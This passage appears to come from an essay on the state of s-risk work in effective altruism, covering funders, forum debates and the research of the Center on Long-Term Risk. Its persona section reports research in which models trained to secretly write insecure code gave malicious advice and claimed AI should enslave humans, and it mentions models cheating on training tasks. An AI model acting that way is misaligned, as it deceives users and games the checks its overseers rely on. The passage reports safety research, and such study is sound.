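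Suppose a donor can pay for a clinic that will certainly help 1,000 people or for a treaty that might help or harm 10²⁰ future beings, with no way to judge which. Under bracketing, she should choose the clinic. Kollin and his co-authors conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over longtermism. This counts against work on both extinction and s-risks, so it gives no reason to switch from one to the other. It does mean that people who have spent years trying to reduce s-risks can doubt whether anyone knows how without caring any less about suffering.

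### Survival or better futures?

EA Forum members considered a closely related choice during the forum's 2025 debate week. They marked on a scale how far they agreed or disagreed that, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. "On the margin" means the question was about the next dollar or hour of work, not about how to divide all money and work.

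A vote of this kind can't measure support for s-risk work. Participants chose whether to take part, and they could want to improve the future for different reasons. If 50 of 100 voters prefer better futures, but 40 of those 50 mainly want to prevent dictatorship or help humanity reach a utopia, then only ten have voted for reducing suffering, and the result looks the same as if all 50 had. A better survey would have a representative sample of longtermists divide a budget between preventing extinction, preventing vast suffering and improving the future in other ways. Repeating it every few years would show whether the arguments had changed anybody's priorities.

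Forethought's *Better Futures* series drew wider attention to the choice between improving the future and making survival likelier. In it, MacAskill argued that there is more room to do the former. The series may help s-risk researchers by making it normal to ask how good the future will be. But it may also direct most of the new interest to other work, since most of the possible improvement may have little to do with suffering.

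Forethought asked for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) to continue its work on preventing AI-enabled coups, investigate digital rights and space governance, and build up the field. That was nearly ten times what the Center on Long-Term Risk requested for the same period. Forethought's subjects could all matter for s-risks, since a permanent dictatorship might be cruel, digital minds without rights might suffer, and settling space could multiply either problem. But a donor could fund the request without considering how much weight suffering deserves.

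### What the s-risk groups do now

In late 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk still described its goal as reducing the worst risks of astronomical suffering. It later changed the wording to "worst-case risks", but other statements show that it kept its original aim. In *About us*, the group says that its primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering and that large amounts of happiness can't easily outweigh extreme suffering. In its annual review for 2025, it states explicitly that it addresses worst-case risks in order to reduce s-risks.

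The research has moved much closer to ordinary AI safety. One of its two main programmes studies the characters, or "personas", that language models adopt. Members of the group contributed to *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which researchers trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The models had apparently learned something about the sort of character who would write such code, as well as how to write it.

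The Center on Long-Term Risk considers malicious personas especially worrying for s-risks, because a powerful system that aimed to hurt people could cause far more suffering than an indifferent one. Its researchers also helped to develop a countermeasure called inoculation prompting, in which an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour is added during training. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with "You always speak in Spanish" added to the examples learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish answers, the model had less to learn from them.

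OpenAI and Anthropic have both followed up the work on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting helps stop models from cheating on their training tasks. This is a success for the Center on Long-Term Risk, and it supports the hope that s-risk research could be useful to people with other priorities. It also means the companies need less help from s-risk researchers, which may be why the center decided in 2026 to concentrate on malevolent personas, as it announced in its *Summer Update 2026*.

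Its other programme, on "safe Pareto improvements", is more clearly distinct from mainstream safety work. These are changes to the way AI systems bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 units of a resource, each demands 60, and each ends up with 10 if they fight. They could agree beforehand to make the demands they would have made anyway, but to settle on 45 each instead of fighting if those demands are incompatible.

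However, by making a clash less harmful, the agreement could tempt each side to demand 80 in the first place. An opponent who would have accepted 40 then gets less or has to go to the second stage. Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads this programme, is studying when such incentives would lead AI systems to refuse an improvement. The group also tests whether current models make rash commitments that would rule out an improvement. It wants to turn the results into specific requests to AI companies, but Center on Long-Term Risk staff report that their "very limited capacity" is holding the work back.

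A classical utilitarian has reason to welcome this research too, because a war between AI systems could destroy a good future as well as create a bad one. The aim of reducing suffering shows mainly in the choice of topic. Of the group's eight summer fellows in 2026, six worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broad questions about how to reduce s-risks. Reducing suffering is still the reason for the work under the wider wording, but a new fellow could complete a useful project without sharing that aim.

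The Center for Reducing Suffering has kept its focus on reducing suffering. For 2026 it planned more research on s-risks and suffering-focused ethics, a second round of its introductory fellowship on s-risks, and the publication of Magnus Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose*. The two groups now divide the work roughly as a reader had proposed to EAF in 2019, with one concentrating on shared problems in AI and the other arguing openly for a set of values.

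### Did the arguments cause the change?

S-risks would probably have become somewhat more prominent even if nobody had tried to persuade longtermists with other values. AI improved much faster than many people had expected, which made problems that depend on very powerful AI seem less remote. 80,000 Hours gives this as the reason for its changes in 2025, and it promoted several other AI problems at the same time.

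The timing is consistent with both explanations. The s-risk profile appeared in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the surge of interest after that release can't explain why 80,000 Hours wrote it. The profile also draws on the Center for Reducing Suffering, which makes direct influence more plausible. The placement under "emerging priorities" came almost three years later, just after 80,000 Hours had decided to concentrate on the transition to a world with advanced AI, and the general explanation seems sufficient for that change.

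Interest in digital minds is harder to attribute. Daniel was warning about their possible suffering in 2017, when few people took the subject seriously, and some who now work on it may have learned of it from him or his colleagues. But anyone who talks to a chatbot can wonder whether it feels anything, and people can want to treat such systems decently without thinking about 10²⁴ lives. Macroscopic, Forethought and 80,000 Hours could each have come to the topic either way.

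Macroscopic's interest in malevolent people looks more like the result of s-risk research. Althaus and Baumann, both known for their work on s-risks, published *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* in 2020, and the EA Forum lists it as background reading on the funder. The article may have persuaded people with other values, or the funder's staff may have cared especially about suffering from the start. If the staff already did, the $30 million would show only how much people who were already convinced can spend, not that they had convinced anyone else.

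Funders could settle some of this by explaining what each grant was competing with. If a foundation wrote that it had chosen research on AI conflict over pandemic prevention because of the risk of vast suffering, that would be good evidence that the arguments had changed its priorities. Open Philanthropy came closest in its 2019 statement about EAF, where it emphasised objectives that people with different values share. The amounts alone don't even show whether s-risks became a higher or lower priority. If spending on s-risks had tripled while spending on AI safety grew tenfold, s-risks would have received more money but become a lower priority.
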